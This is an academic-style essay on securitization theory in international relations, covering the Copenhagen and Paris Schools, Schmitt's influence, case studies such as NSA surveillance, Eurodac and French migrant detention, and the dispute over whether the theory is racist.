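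McGillen's explanation is that a message works best if it frightens people and then relieves the fear. The evidence for this is weaker. Average fear peaked at only 2.4 on a seven-point scale, and its correlation with perceived threat was only 0.26. Peak fear did not predict support for government action once McGillen controlled for people's beliefs. Two beliefs did predict support: that the problem was dangerous and urgent, and that the government could do something about it. Together, they accounted for about half of the variation in support.

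McGillen then modelled how each person's fear changed during the article. In the hopeful group, this change predicted perceived threat with a standardized coefficient of 0.383. The coefficient was 0.382 in the discouraged group, but McGillen set it aside because that model fitted the data poorly. That is a good reason to distrust the coefficient, but it doesn't show that rising and falling fear has a special effect. The hopeful article may simply have been more convincing.

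The other three experiments tested whether reminders of death change people's reactions to a security claim. They drew on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people cling to their existing beliefs. The second and third experiments found no effect. In the fourth, sceptics who had thought about death saw climate change as somewhat more threatening, by about 0.3 standard deviations, although the theory implies they should have become more dismissive of it. Their support for action did not differ significantly. McGillen ran the studies during the COVID-19 pandemic, when participants may already have had death in mind, but a replication by 21 laboratories with 2,200 participants had also failed to find the theory's main effect.

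None of this shows whether threat claims win support for extraordinary measures. Everyone in the first experiment read the warning, so there is no way to tell how they would have answered without it. In the second experiment, the climate articles produced more fear than a neutral text, but McGillen did not ask those participants what they wanted the government to do. When he did ask about support, he asked about "immediate" action, which could mean an ordinary foreign-aid programme, and not about measures such as closing a court or banning a protest.

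Another problem is that McGillen removed some answers as inconsistent, including those of people who rated corruption as extremely severe and urgent but not as a security threat. These people may have clicked carelessly, but they may also have held the sensible opinion that corruption is a terrible problem for someone other than the security services to solve. Securitization theory exists largely because people can disagree about whether a serious problem should be treated as a security issue.

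### Being convinced and recognizing a claim

Better experiments would do little to change Wæver and Vuori's view, because experiments measure the effects of a warning, while the two scholars care about the illocutionary act, which is what a speaker does in giving the warning. That act concerns rights and duties. The prime minister claims a power over the wells and asks farmers to accept a duty to give them up.

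Vuori denies that this view ignores listeners. Speech act theory has always required what Austin called uptake, meaning that the hearer understands what the speaker is doing. Farmers who hear the broadcast must understand that it is a warning and a claim to special powers, but they need not believe it. Vuori adds that even a failed move changes the situation. If parliament laughs at the prime minister, she has still told the country that she is willing to send soldiers to the wells, and people will hear her next speech differently.

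He also shares Wæver's worry that explaining securitization by its context leaves nobody responsible for it. That worry seems overstated. A swindler may succeed because his victims are lonely and trusting, but that doesn't make him less guilty. Similarly, Balzacq can study why an audience believed a leader and still blame the leader for misleading it.

But the distinction is useful, because "acceptance" can mean being convinced or recognizing somebody's authority to act, and people often do one without the other. An MP may doubt the whole claim about the sixty days and still vote for the decree out of party loyalty, and a soldier may think it absurd and still guard the well. A survey would record both as sceptics, but the prime minister would still have her decree and the wells. The opposite happened to the Canadian screening agency, whose audience believed in the threat but gave the agency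 nothing.

Recognition is also easier to observe, since votes, court rulings and obeyed orders leave records. But the utterance alone is still not enough. The prime minister can claim a power by speaking, but she has it only if other people treat her as if she does. So the critics are right that somebody has to go along with the claim, even though persuasion is a separate matter, as Wæver and Vuori say.

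### Measures adopted in secret

Secret measures are the hardest case for any theory that requires an audience. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without court warrants. The public didn't find out until *The New York Times* reported the program in December 2005, so for four years people could neither accept nor reject an extraordinary measure taken in the name of security.

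Wertman and Kaunert reply that even a covert process has an audience that somebody must convince. The surveillance programme partly supports their view. Government lawyers had to review it regularly, and in March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that it was legal. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed parts of it after senior officials threatened to resign. These officials were a small but real audience, because their refusal had consequences. The few members of Congress who received briefings are a more doubtful example, since they had to keep the secret and could do little to stop the programme.

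If this reply went any further, the audience requirement would exclude only a ruler who does everything personally. Almost every order has a recipient, so a general who tells a captain to open some letters would also have an "audience".

The Copenhagen School's answer, which it gave for secret military budgets, is that someone once argued publicly for letting officials handle such matters in secret. Bush's lawyers argued similarly that Congress had implicitly permitted the surveillance when it authorized force against those responsible for the attacks. Some members of Congress replied that they had never imagined they were approving such surveillance. It is hard to see how people can accept a measure they don't know about, and if the theory counts this as acceptance, its requirement of audience consent is very weak.

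Floyd concludes, more radically, that the audience is "a normative concept in analytical disguise". On this view, Wæver thinks leaders should have to justify emergency powers to others, and he has written that hope into his description of how security works. Côté considers this a selective reading of the Copenhagen School, and Wertman and Kaunert agree. Secret surveillance nevertheless looks like good evidence for Floyd. If securitization required a public audience, the programme would have become securitization only when a newspaper exposed it, after years of interceptions.

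The public did become involved after the programme was exposed, though. Bush openly defended it as a protection against terrorism, and in 2008 Congress passed a law that put much of this kind of surveillance on a legal footing. The public argument was supposed to come before the measure, but it took place years later, when the agency already had the equipment and staff and was using them routinely. Balzacq, a leading advocate of putting the audience at the centre of the theory, acknowledged in 2008 that securitization sometimes has social and political consequences without an audience's explicit assent. He turned to studying the policy tools that governments use.

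## The Paris School: threats made by the daily work of agencies

Balzacq's interest in policy tools brought him close to a group of scholars who had long argued that insecurity comes less from leaders announcing threats than from police, border and intelligence officials sorting, watching and ranking dangers every day. The group's central figures are Didier Bigo, a French political scientist who led a research centre on conflict in Paris, and Jef Huysmans, who taught at the Open University in Britain when he wrote his main book on the subject.

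Bigo denies that security has to be about survival, or even about urgency. *Moving Forward Together* (Bourbeau, 2014) quotes his 2001 definition of security as "an attempt at insecuritisation of daily life by the security professionals", together with an increase in what the police are able to do. "Insecuritisation" here means that officials keep up a mild, lasting worry, for example about foreigners or certain suburbs, that never becomes an emergency. In a 2002 article on immigration, Bigo called this the "governmentality of unease", using the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the ways in which authorities steer people's conduct.

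Suppose the prime minister had never made her broadcast about the sixty days of water. Instead, a water inspectorate starts a register of wells and marks the farmers who seem to pump too much. Most of them live in the south, where the inspectors happen to do most of their checks. The police ask to use the register to look for smugglers. Ten years later, officials and neighbours think of southern farmers as a risk, although no leader has called them one and the inspectorate has broken no rule.

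*Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), a joint statement of this approach by five authors including Bigo, uses the term "(in)securitization" to mean that a measure which makes some people feel safe makes others afraid, as the register does with the southern farmers. It also claims that any attempt at maximum security always provokes maximum insecurity. That is too strong, since the Dutch dikes protect millions of people and don't seem to frighten anyone. The claim is more plausible for measures that work by sorting people.

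### Field, habitus and technique

Two of the school's main concepts, field and capital, come from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is an area of social life in which rivals compete for something they all value. Academic philosophers, for example, disagree about nearly everything, but they agree that it matters who wins the argument, though outsiders may not see why. A person's position in a field depends on their capital, which can be money, contacts, rank or reputation.

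Bigo treats security professionals as a field whose members compete for the authority to say what the dangers are. Together they also have authority over outsiders, who find it hard to contradict them. He adds that this field crosses national borders. A French drugs officer may have more in common with a German drugs officer than with a French health ministry official who also works on drugs.

Habitus is Bourdieu's word for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their position and training. These dispositions feel like common sense, and they shape what people notice without a deliberate choice. For example, a customs officer looks at a lorry and sees places to hide things, while a refugee lawyer may think about whether the people inside can breathe.

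The school takes from Foucault the idea that authorities govern as much through techniques, such as forms, registers, categories and the layout of buildings, as through commands. Foucault called a whole arrangement of these techniques, together with the related laws and expert claims, a *dispositif*. Huysmans, in *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006), treats security itself as a technique of this kind. He started from a discomfort much like Wæver's. When a colleague wanted to find out whether migration was a real or an imagined threat, Huysmans felt that asking the question did some harm whatever the answer. Officials who treat refugees as a humanitarian matter can see them as people with rights, but if they treat refugees as a security matter, the relationship starts from distrust.

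Law can be a technique too. Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues describe the French "waiting zones", where the authorities hold foreigners who arrive at an airport, port or station without permission to enter. A person in the zone is physically in France but has not legally entered it, so she has weaker rights of appeal and less access to a judge. If she goes to hospital, she is still legally in the zone. Parliament created these rules through ordinary legislation, without declaring an emergency. The zones are therefore hard to count as security policy by the Copenhagen School's standard of rule-breaking, which seems a good reason to want another standard.

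### How separate dangers become one

Bigo's account of how threats grow starts with rivalry among police forces, customs services, intelligence agencies and armies. They compete for budgets and missions, and some of them needed new missions after the Cold War. Each benefits if ministers agree that the danger it handles comes first. An agency that tracks drug smugglers, for instance, gains a good deal if people believe that drug money pays for terrorism.

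Agencies win these arguments partly with knowledge that nobody else has. They keep the files, choose the categories and compile the statistics, and they can cite intelligence they are not free to share. Much of what they claim to know is about the future, which makes it hard to check. In *The State and Surveillance*, a published conversation, Bigo and Delmas-Marty discuss Philip K. Dick's story about a police unit that arrests people before they can commit crimes. The unit's chief admits that the prisoners have broken no law. Because the arrests prevent them from acting, nobody can show that he was wrong about what they would have done. Real agencies have a milder version of this advantage, because the absence of an attack can mean either that surveillance worked or that there were no attackers.

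As they compete, the agencies also take on each other's work. Western states came to use police at home and armies abroad, though the separation was never complete. France's gendarmes are police with military status, and European armies policed the colonies. Since the 1970s, police have increasingly worked abroad against terrorism and organized crime, while soldiers have taken on counter-terrorism at home and something like police work on peacekeeping missions. Security forces took policing methods from Northern Ireland to Kosovo and then back to Britain.

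Bigo compares the result to a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist that has only one side, so it has no separate inside and outside. Internal and external security still have different names and ministries, but officials no longer agree on where one stops and the other starts. People who work between the two, such as customs officers and police liaison officers posted abroad, used to be marginal and have become more important.

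The agencies stay separate and keep quarrelling, but they come to see the enemy as somebody hiding among ordinary people, whom they have to pick out. This makes it natural to place terrorism, organized crime, drugs, illegal immigration and asylum on a single line, which Bigo calls the security continuum. Any one link may be reasonable, since some terrorists travel on forged papers and some smugglers carry migrants. But the continuum also spreads suspicion from one group to another. Officials who have earned trust by catching terrorists and counterfeiters apply the same suspicion to people crossing borders, and even to people born in the country whose parents were foreign.

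European integration gave officials a reason to make these links. Huysmans traces this to the mid-1980s, when governments began planning to remove checks at the borders between them. Open borders would let criminals cross as freely as lorries and tourists, so cooperation on border control, terrorism, drugs, organized crime, migration and asylum developed as one package of "internal security".

Bigo calls the resulting system of control a "ban-opticon". The name plays on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. Foucault made the design famous as a model of surveillance. Bigo thinks only a few officials dream of watching everybody. Agencies mostly pick out categories of people for what they might do in future, and make travel quick and comfortable for everyone else, which may help explain why the majority seldom objects. More recently,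 Bigo has argued that the list of suspect categories is growing to include everyone, which would weaken his contrast with the panopticon.

### Eurodac: from asylum claims to murder inquiries

In the last step of the mechanism, agencies apply tools built for one problem to the next. Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, is a good example because its purposes are written into law, so anyone can see when they changed.

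Eurodac began operating in January 2003 to settle the administrative question of which member state was responsible for an asylum claim. Under EU rules, only one state is responsible for each claim, often the one where the person first entered the EU. Officials took the fingerprints of every applicant aged 14 or over and checked whether another country had already recorded them. The system also stored the prints of people whom border guards caught crossing the EU's outer border illegally. The police could not use it to investigate crimes.

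In 2007 the member states' interior ministers asked for that to change. The European Commission proposed police access in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 to help the rest of its asylum reform progress, and brought it back in 2012. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that nobody had shown why the police needed it. Governments and the European Parliament agreed to it in 2013. Since July 2015, national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, have been able to search Eurodac in cases of terrorism and other serious crime, but they must try certain other databases first. A further law, passed in 2024 with a start date of June 2026, lowered the minimum age to six, added facial images, and provided for flagging people whom officials consider a possible threat to internal security.

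Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues observed in 2010 that EU security databases were always under pressure to extend their functions, and Eurodac fits this pattern. They also argue that a tool carries an image of the threat within it. Suppose detectives find an unknown fingerprint at a murder scene. If it belongs to an asylum seeker, Eurodac may give them a name. If it belongs to a citizen who has never had trouble with the police, there is probably no record of it. Even if both groups commit murder at the same rate, the police will identify more of the asylum seekers who do, and people who look at the list of solved cases may conclude that asylum seekers are more dangerous, even if nobody has lied or made a speech about them.

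That argument is about what such a database could do, and measuring the effect would require crime records. Eurodac is also weaker evidence for the first step in Bigo's mechanism. Ministers asked for police access, but the record doesn't show whether they did so because rival agencies were competing for attention or because detectives had cases they could not solve.

### Officials who believe what they see

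Bigo thinks that bureaucrats want bigger budgets, and his 2002 article relates the focus on immigrants directly to competition for budgets and missions. But the idea of habitus adds a less cynical explanation. Surgeons recommend operations more often than other doctors do, and most of them are not thinking about their fees. They have spent years learning to see what surgery can fix. An intelligence officer who has spent twenty years looking for hidden enemies may likewise sincerely see one in an ambiguous file. Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues quote the political scientist Vincent Pouliot, who follows Bourdieu in saying that a practice can be directed at a goal "without being consciously informed by it".

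If officials inflate threats only to get money, their private notes should be calmer than their public statements, and they should lose interest in a threat that no longer brings in money. If habitus is responsible, their private notes should be just as alarmed as their public statements, and they may hold on to a threat that brings them nothing. Officials with different training should also disagree about whether the same evidence shows a threat, even when they would gain equally from saying it does.

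Bigo does not always distinguish sincere officials from strategic ones. In another passage that Bourbeau quotes, he describes institutions that play with people's unease, or "encourage it if it does not yet exist", to confirm their role as protectors. That sounds a lot like a strategy. Probably both kinds of official exist, and the same person may be sincere at one time and strategic at another, such as when the budget is due.

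### Politicians, judges and the public

Many critics think this account gives too much weight to officials. Security professionals did not pass the Eurodac laws. Bourbeau complains that Bigo's model focuses almost exclusively on such professionals and assigns them fixed positions in a structure of social power. He points out that people can speak with authority without being authorized to, and that other researchers have found that journalists, religious figures and campaign groups help turn issues into security matters.

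Officials may also have been responding to voters who were already anxious about migration. Lahav (2013) argues that migration became firmly established as a security issue in rich democracies only during the 1990s, when people's worries about identity and quality of life combined with fears for their physical safety. Bigo would probably answer that people learned to connect immigration with crime partly from the statistics and warnings that agencies produced. Both could be true, and measuring how much each contributed would require opinion surveys from before and after the agencies' campaigns.

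Courts fit the Paris School even less well, because they can stop an agency's routine. In February 1992 France's Constitutional Council struck down a first attempt to legalize the detention of foreigners in transit areas because it gave judges too little control. Parliament passed a new version that July with more judicial supervision. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France had unlawfully deprived four Somali asylum seekers of their liberty at Orly airport.

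These were real defeats for the government, and a theory of security in democracies should account for them. But they changed the conditions of detention without ending it. By Bourbeau's figures, France detained about 3,900 migrants in 1992, 5,000 in 1996 and more than 7,000 in 1998. The courts seem to have made detention both more lawful and more durable, roughly as one would expect from the school's view of ordinary law.

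### What would count against it?

That last point also shows a weakness in the theory. Judges rejected the first law, and a follower of Bigo can say that they helped to make detention normal. If they had approved it, the same follower could have said that courts serve the security field. Because the theory fits either ruling, the rejection gives it little support.

The vocabulary makes this worse. Foucault's *dispositif* includes "the said as much as the unsaid", so the term excludes little. Cooperation and conflict between agencies both fit the theory, the first as building a transnational field and the second as a struggle within it. To test the mechanism, researchers would need cases where it could have failed. They could compare databases that acquired new purposes with databases that did not, or check whether the threats handled by agencies that lost the competition faded from public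 life. If problems joined the continuum regardless of which agencies were strong, Bigo would be wrong about the cause.

Bourbeau adds that an account built on routine does not easily explain change. If officials mostly repeat what their training disposes them to do, it is not obvious why France went from treating immigration as a solution to its economic and demographic problems to treating it as a danger within a few decades. Bigo can point to shifts in the balance between agencies, but his theory does little to explain when these shifts happen.

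Another problem, which Wæver raised with Huysmans, is how to tell whether a small routine measure counts as security. Every state keeps registers and sorts people, and tax offices do both as part of their ordinary work. Bigo's article on immigration lists hospitals, schools, banks and television journalists among those for whom the security view of migration matters. If they all produce insecurity, the word "security" may come to cover most of public administration. The traditionalist Stephen Walt made much the same complaint about the wideners, although they had only added new threats.

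Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues reply that security has no core meaning to stretch. They see it as a label that powerful groups use to decide who deserves protection and who can be sacrificed, and they think researchers should follow how those groups use it. This position is consistent, but it concedes something to the Copenhagen School, because someone has to apply the label before a researcher can follow its use. The ban-opticon might offer a better limit. Under that limit, an office does security work if it treats a category of people as dangerous because of what they might do, whatever the office calls itself. This would mostly exclude a tax office that only records what people earned, though some hard cases would remain.

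### Putting speeches and routines together

Several people on both sides have tried to combine the two accounts. In 2006, 25 scholars, including Bigo, Huysmans, Balzacq and Wæver, published the C.A.S.E. Collective's manifesto, *Critical Approaches to Security in Europe*. *My Critique is Bigger than Yours* (2009) describes it as an attempt to bridge the gaps opening up between critical approaches to security. In a book also published in 2006, Huysmans wrote that he wanted to work the Copenhagen and Paris approaches into one another "rather than opposing them". Buzan, who co-edited the series the book appeared in, wrote a friendly preface.

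In a 2016 review, Balzacq and colleagues suggest keeping the Copenhagen School's interest in language but adding an "analytics of government", drawn from scholars who use Foucault. This means asking how authorities see a problem, how they think about it, what they do, and what kinds of people they create by doing it. In Eurodac, officials see a set of fingerprints and ask whether those prints are already in the system. If they are, officials may send the person back to another country. The person has become an "applicant" or an "irregular crosser", with a file that will be kept for years. A study of ministers' speeches would show none of this, but it could show how ministers later justified giving the police access to the database.

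Bourbeau makes the most detailed attempt, using France as his case. He calls the Copenhagen account a logic of exception and the Paris account a logic of routine, and finds that both operated there. Many speeches presented migration as a threat. In November 1991 the interior minister, Philippe Marchand, said that uncontrolled migration would threaten France's fundamental national interest. In 1993 Charles Pasqua, interior minister since March, warned that illegal immigration could make national cohesion "explode". Editorials in the newspaper *Le Figaro* called for a "new form of war" against it. Asylum applications in France had meanwhile fallen from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992, although the number of refugees worldwide had doubled to 18 million since 1984.

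The routine of detaining migrants already existed when the law of July 1992 recognized it. After a Socialist government took office in 1997, the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, spoke about migration in rather positive terms, but detention continued to grow. Not every change made it harsher, since the Red Cross and other organizations gained some access to the centres from 1995. In February 2001, the crew of a freighter, the *East Sea*, ran it aground on the Riviera with 910 Kurdish migrants aboard. Jospin did not declare them a threat to France, but within hours the authorities had turned a nearby military base into a detention centre and were holding all of them there, including the children.

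Bourbeau concludes that researchers should stop asking whether speeches or routines come first and ask how they reinforce each other. This approach suits a case like France, but evidence can sometimes show which came first. The *East Sea* case is not conclusive by itself, because the Copenhagen School could say that Jospin's officials were relying on Pasqua's old argument, just as defence ministries rely on old arguments about invasion. The practice that the 1992 law recognized is stronger evidence. Officials were detaining migrants before Marchand and Pasqua made their speeches, so those speeches cannot have started the practice. To find out whether the detentions helped persuade the two ministers that migrants were dangerous, someone would have to know what the border police were telling them.

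## Critics of emergency politics and the influence of Carl Schmitt

The term "exception" in Bourbeau's logic of exception comes from Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), the German jurist who argued that every legal order depends on someone with the power to suspend it. Most securitization scholars fear that power. But several have noticed that the Copenhagen School describes security much as Schmitt described politics, and they disagree about how important the similarity is.

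### Schmitt's sovereign and Schmitt's enemy

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning the situation in which the state suspends the law to save itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he reasoned that law works only when life is fairly normal, so somebody has to restore order before judges can apply it. Lawmakers can't foresee every emergency or list in advance what it will take to end one. At best, a constitution can name the person who decides, and Schmitt thought even this was optional. If a general is in fact able to suspend the whole legal order and impose a new one, the general is sovereign, whatever the constitution says.

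This argument has some weaknesses. A constitution can set conditions for declaring an emergency, limit what the government may do in it, and make emergency powers expire. In many democracies today, probably nobody could suspend all the laws, and it would be odd to conclude that these countries have no legal order.

Schmitt's other important idea, from *The Concept of the Political* (first published in 1927), is that politics rests on telling friend from enemy. By "enemy" he meant a group that one's own group might have to fight and kill, not a person one dislikes. Any difference between groups, such as religion, class or language, becomes political once people feel it strongly enough to go to war over. The enemy need not be wicked, in his view. In *‘Postmodernising’ Security*, posted by Library of Social Science (2015), Andreas Behnke stresses that Schmitt's enemy is a recognized equal, whom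 one fights within limits and does not try to convert or annihilate.

Given Schmitt's own career, those limits are not very reassuring. He had not supported the Nazis before Hitler came to power, but he sided with them in 1933 and became known as their "Crown Jurist". He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, worked to purge German law of Jewish influence, and never repented. Academic rivals, who thought he had converted to advance his career, forced him out of his powerful position in 1936.

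A theory that borrows from Schmitt may also inherit whatever led him to support the Nazi regime. Some scholars blame his ambition and think that his earlier analysis of constitutions stands on its own. Others argue that his hostility to liberal law, together with his antisemitism, disposed him to support the regime. The second group seems to have the better case, because if no law can bind the sovereign in an emergency, a lawyer has very little basis for objecting to killings that the sovereign calls necessary.

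### Williams's comparison and Wæver's defence

In an influential 2003 article, Michael Williams argued that securitization theory has the structure of Schmitt's politics. Schmitt thought any difference could become political if it was intense enough, and the Copenhagen School thinks any issue can become a security issue if somebody successfully presents it as a matter of survival. In both accounts, the subject matters less than the intensity. Both also involve a decision that the facts alone can't settle and that frees the person who makes it from the usual rules. For example, a prime minister facing a water emergency can't determine from reservoir measurements alone whether to close the courts. If she closes them and nobody stops her, she resembles Schmitt's sovereign.

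Wæver accepts part of this. According to Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), he has said that his idea of security draws on Schmitt but his idea of politics follows Hannah Arendt, a German-born philosopher who fled the Nazis. For Arendt, politics happens when people who are equal but different debate and act together to build a common world. Wæver therefore thinks an emergency interrupts politics, whereas Schmitt thought it revealed what politics really is.

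Wæver can therefore say that he describes Schmitt's kind of politics to limit it, not to recommend it. In 1995 he summed up his aim as "less security, more politics!", and Critical Legal Thinking describes the theory as an inverted, critical version of Schmitt's doctrine.

His other defence is that Schmitt leaves the decision to a single decision-maker, while securitization depends on other people. Williams himself thought that this limited Schmitt's influence on the theory, because an audience that has to accept a claim can ask for reasons and refuse. Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, reviewed 83 journal articles and found that the image of a lone speaker declaring an exception, which they call a "caricature" of Schmitt, appears mainly as a straw man. They explain that, in Wæver's view, the speaker cannot complete the act alone.

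This defence is weaker than it looks, because Schmitt's sovereign also needs other people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, a sovereign could hardly suspend the law without the support of a large and powerful group. The difference is that Wæver wants leaders to have to justify themselves to people who can refuse, whereas Schmitt's sovereign needs followers but doesn't have to justify himself to them. This is more a moral difference than a disagreement about how emergencies work, which fits Floyd's suspicion that the audience is really a moral requirement.

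Wæver's 1995 essay is also closer to Schmitt than his later work is. It gives the audience no formal role, and it calls security a *jus necessitatis* (a right of necessity) for threatened elites, "and this it must remain". Wæver meant that critics should work with the concept as it is, without pretending that it means something nicer, but a reader could reasonably think he had conceded a lot.

### The case for less security

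In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility* (2020), a long reply to critics, the theory's founders, Wæver and Buzan, name three drawbacks of any securitization: it creates a sense that there is no alternative, reduces choices, and gives more power to a smaller elite.

The first two harms come largely from urgency. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, a long and complicated law that widened the government's surveillance powers. Only one senator voted against it. Perhaps most of it would have passed anyway, but six weeks did not give Congress enough time to find out which parts were necessary.

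Power moves to the executive partly because ministers can act faster than parliaments and partly because they know more. PRIO's *Securitization, Technology and Transformation of Warfare*, a project that Wæver led from 2004 to 2009, describes a "security state" in which power and information bypass public debate. Hansen notes that officials who invoke security can also keep information from the public, so people who accept a threat claim may never learn the facts that would change their minds. She calls their acceptance a leap of faith. If the prime minister classified the reservoir readings, for example, the lake could be half full by October and the farmers would have no way to show that she no longer needed their wells.

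Claiming that the state's survival is at stake can also turn opponents into enemies, because anyone who obstructs the government then seems to be helping the threat. In December 2001 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, told a Senate committee that critics who frightened people with "phantoms of lost liberty" were aiding terrorists. A politician could not plausibly say this about critics of a road-building plan, because the state's survival does not depend on it.

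None of these effects is automatic. After the London bombings of July 2005, the British police asked for the power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, and Tony Blair's government supported them. *The Sun*, a popular newspaper, called the MPs who voted against it traitors. But Parliament debated the proposal, and the government lost by 322 votes to 291. MPs then agreed to 28 days, which still doubled the existing limit.

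In *Is securitization a negative concept?* (2012), Roe objects that scholars debating whether securitization is bad have mostly accepted a fixed, "Schmittian" logic of security. The British vote supports him, since MPs treated the matter as urgent but still argued about it in the normal way. Wæver and Buzan themselves describe the damage to democracy as a tendency and allow that the urgency may sometimes be worth that damage.

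### The environment as a test case

Wæver's best-known argument for treating fewer issues as security matters concerns the environment. He thought it was a mistake to call environmental damage a security threat, partly because pollution is usually unintentional. The case for the label is that national security has, as Buzan wrote, "enormous power" to mobilize people, and environmental dangers may be large enough to need that power.

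He drew on Richard Moss for his point about centralized action. Soldiers and intelligence officers have the means to repel an invasion, but pollution comes from millions of farms, boilers and cars in many countries.

Daniel Deudney worried about the feelings that the security label stirs up. Nationalism, which campaigners might hope to use for the good of the planet, is closely linked to war and to thinking in terms of "us" and "them". Deudney compared taking these out of nationalism to taking the sex out of rock and roll.

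The idea of security also has a conservative bias, because it means defending what already exists. Environmentalists often want to change what exists, including how people travel, farm and heat their homes. Some critics instead feared that talk of ecological survival would give the far left an excuse for controlling everyone's life. Wæver thought there was some risk of this too.

These arguments imply that if the prime minister treats the water shortage as a security threat, she will probably look for someone who is threatening the capital, and the southern farmers are the easiest to find. Soldiers can seize their wells within days, but they can't do much about the capital's leaking pipes, or about water so cheap that farmers grow rice in a dry country. Meters and higher prices would deal with the waste, but they won't fill a reservoir in sixty days. So Wæver's argument is strong for slow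 problems with many causes, as most environmental problems are, and weaker for a sudden shortage.

It also matters whether anyone asks for special powers. In May 2019 the British House of Commons declared an "environment and climate emergency", but this gave ministers no emergency powers. The following month Parliament used its normal procedures to set a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050. Wæver could fairly reply that this was not securitization in his sense, but that would mean campaigners can sometimes use alarming language without causing the consequences he feared.

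### Aradau and Huysmans on what the exception leaves out

Claudia Aradau agrees that security politics is bad for democracy, but doubts that returning to ordinary politics is enough. In *Security and the democratic scene* (2004), Aradau objects that security politics replaces slow procedures, which give people time to disagree, with fast ones, and that it divides people into those worth protecting and those who are dangerous. Desecuritization removes the emergency but does not settle what kind of politics should follow.

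Aradau also rejects an alternative popular among critical scholars, the view that real security means freeing people from poverty and oppression. That view still makes freedom a kind of security, and making one group secure often involves treating another as a danger. Aradau wants to separate emancipation from security, and argues that emancipation begins when excluded people claim the same rights as everyone else. The southern farmers on the water inspectorate's list of heavy users would gain little if officials merely stopped calling them a risk, and more if they established that they have as much right to water, and to a hearing, as people in the capital.

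Wæver and Buzan admit that Aradau had a point. They had assumed too readily that an issue leaving security politics would return to public debate, when it might instead pass to experts who manage it as a technical risk. For example, a water board could take over from the army without ever consulting the farmers.

Aradau's defence of slow procedures needs a qualification, because delay often helps whoever benefits from the present rules. The US Senate's ordinary procedure gave senators plenty of time to disagree, and in 1964 southern senators talked for about two months to prevent a vote on the Civil Rights Act, which banned racial segregation in public places.

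Huysmans made a different criticism in 2008, arguing that talk of the exception leaves out society. Schmitt's account has a sovereign who decides and a law that the sovereign suspends. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who built on Schmitt, adds people whom the law has abandoned, leaving them wholly exposed to the sovereign's power. Neither account leaves much room for the unions, journalists, lawyers, churches and campaigners through whom most people in a democracy resist or bargain with the state.

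The American government's repeated court losses over its prison at Guantánamo Bay are hard to explain if one sees only a sovereign and his victims. Many writers described the prison as a place outside the law, and the Bush administration did try to keep it beyond the reach of American courts. But lawyers for the prisoners kept suing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that federal courts could hear the prisoners' cases, and in 2008 that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. These victories were limited, because the prison stayed open.

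Huysmans also criticizes the school's preference for desecuritization. According to Hansen's summary, he considers it technical and managerial rather than truly political or ethical. That is a little harsh, since wanting leaders to justify their powers is an ethical position. But the preference does assume that normal politics is better than emergency politics.

### When ordinary politics is the problem

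Excluding people from politics doesn't always require emergency measures. In 1890 Mississippi adopted a constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test, which officials used to keep black people from voting. In 1964 only about 7% of black adults in the state were registered. For most of that time, no one had to declare an emergency, because officials could exclude black voters through routine paperwork and fees.

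Emergency measures did not always favour the people in charge, either. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock, saying he wanted to prevent violence. President Dwight Eisenhower then sent paratroopers to escort the students in. Both men used soldiers in the name of order, but their purposes differed, and someone who judged the two deployments only by a general preference for less security would have no way to distinguish them.

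The Copenhagen School could reply that white politicians had long presented black voters as a danger to their society, so the rules in Mississippi were an old securitization that had become routine. There is a lot of truth in this, but it makes the contrast between ordinary and emergency politics much less useful, because the worst features of ordinary politics then count as security.

The school had already recognized that ordinary politics can serve the powerful. Its 1998 book, in a passage Wæver and Buzan quote in their reply, says rich liberal states made a self-serving choice when they treated trade and finance as normal market business. Poorer countries thought these arrangements endangered them, but the rich states could dismiss the complaint by saying it had nothing to do with security.

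### The dispute over racism

Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019), in *Is securitization theory racist?*, made the much more serious charge that racist thought is part of the theory's foundations. On their reading, the theory presents normal politics as reasoned, civilized dialogue, and securitization as a possible slide back into a "state of nature", the lawless condition Hobbes imagined would exist without government. They say it puts Europe at the civilized end and Africa at the lawless end, while playing down colonial violence and the racial violence of normal liberal politics. On this account, the theorist ends up defending order at the expense of justice.

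The article appeared online in August 2019 and in the journal *Security Dialogue* in February 2020. It included a statement that the argument was "not a personal indictment of any particular author", as quoted in Quillette's hostile *Meet Critical Theorists' Latest Target* (2020). Wæver and Buzan still took it personally because they had founded the theory. They published a short reply in the journal and a much longer one online, in which they called the charge libellous and said the journal should retract the article.

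Their strongest evidence concerns the article's three longest quotations from their work, all of which they call misleading. Two come from a passage in which the 1998 book sets out a traditionalist's position before distancing itself from it. The longest is by another scholar, Marina Sbisà. Wæver used it as the epigraph to a 2015 article, but Howell and Richter-Montpetit presented it as his own words and relied on it for their claim about the state of nature. The journal issued a correction, but Wæver and Buzan say it fixed only one of the two places where the error occurred.

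They answer that "normal politics" means whatever was normal in a society before somebody claimed an exception, so it need not be liberal, civilized or European. The 1998 book does say that undemocratic societies have rules too, and that a leader there can securitize an issue by breaking them. They add that their work presents Europe as exceptionally violent in the past and prone to new securitizations, especially over identity and migration. They say most of their references to Samuel Huntington and Robert Kaplan, two American writers whom their critics consider racist, present those writers' warnings as examples of securitization without endorsing them.

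Wæver and Buzan clearly have the stronger argument about the texts. A claim about a theory's foundations needs accurate quotations, and misattributing the longest one is a bad mistake. Duck of Minerva's *It isn't just about Wæver and Buzan* (2020) also calls the critics' reading tendentious and objects to their conclusion that security studies should drop the theory and even the word "securitization".

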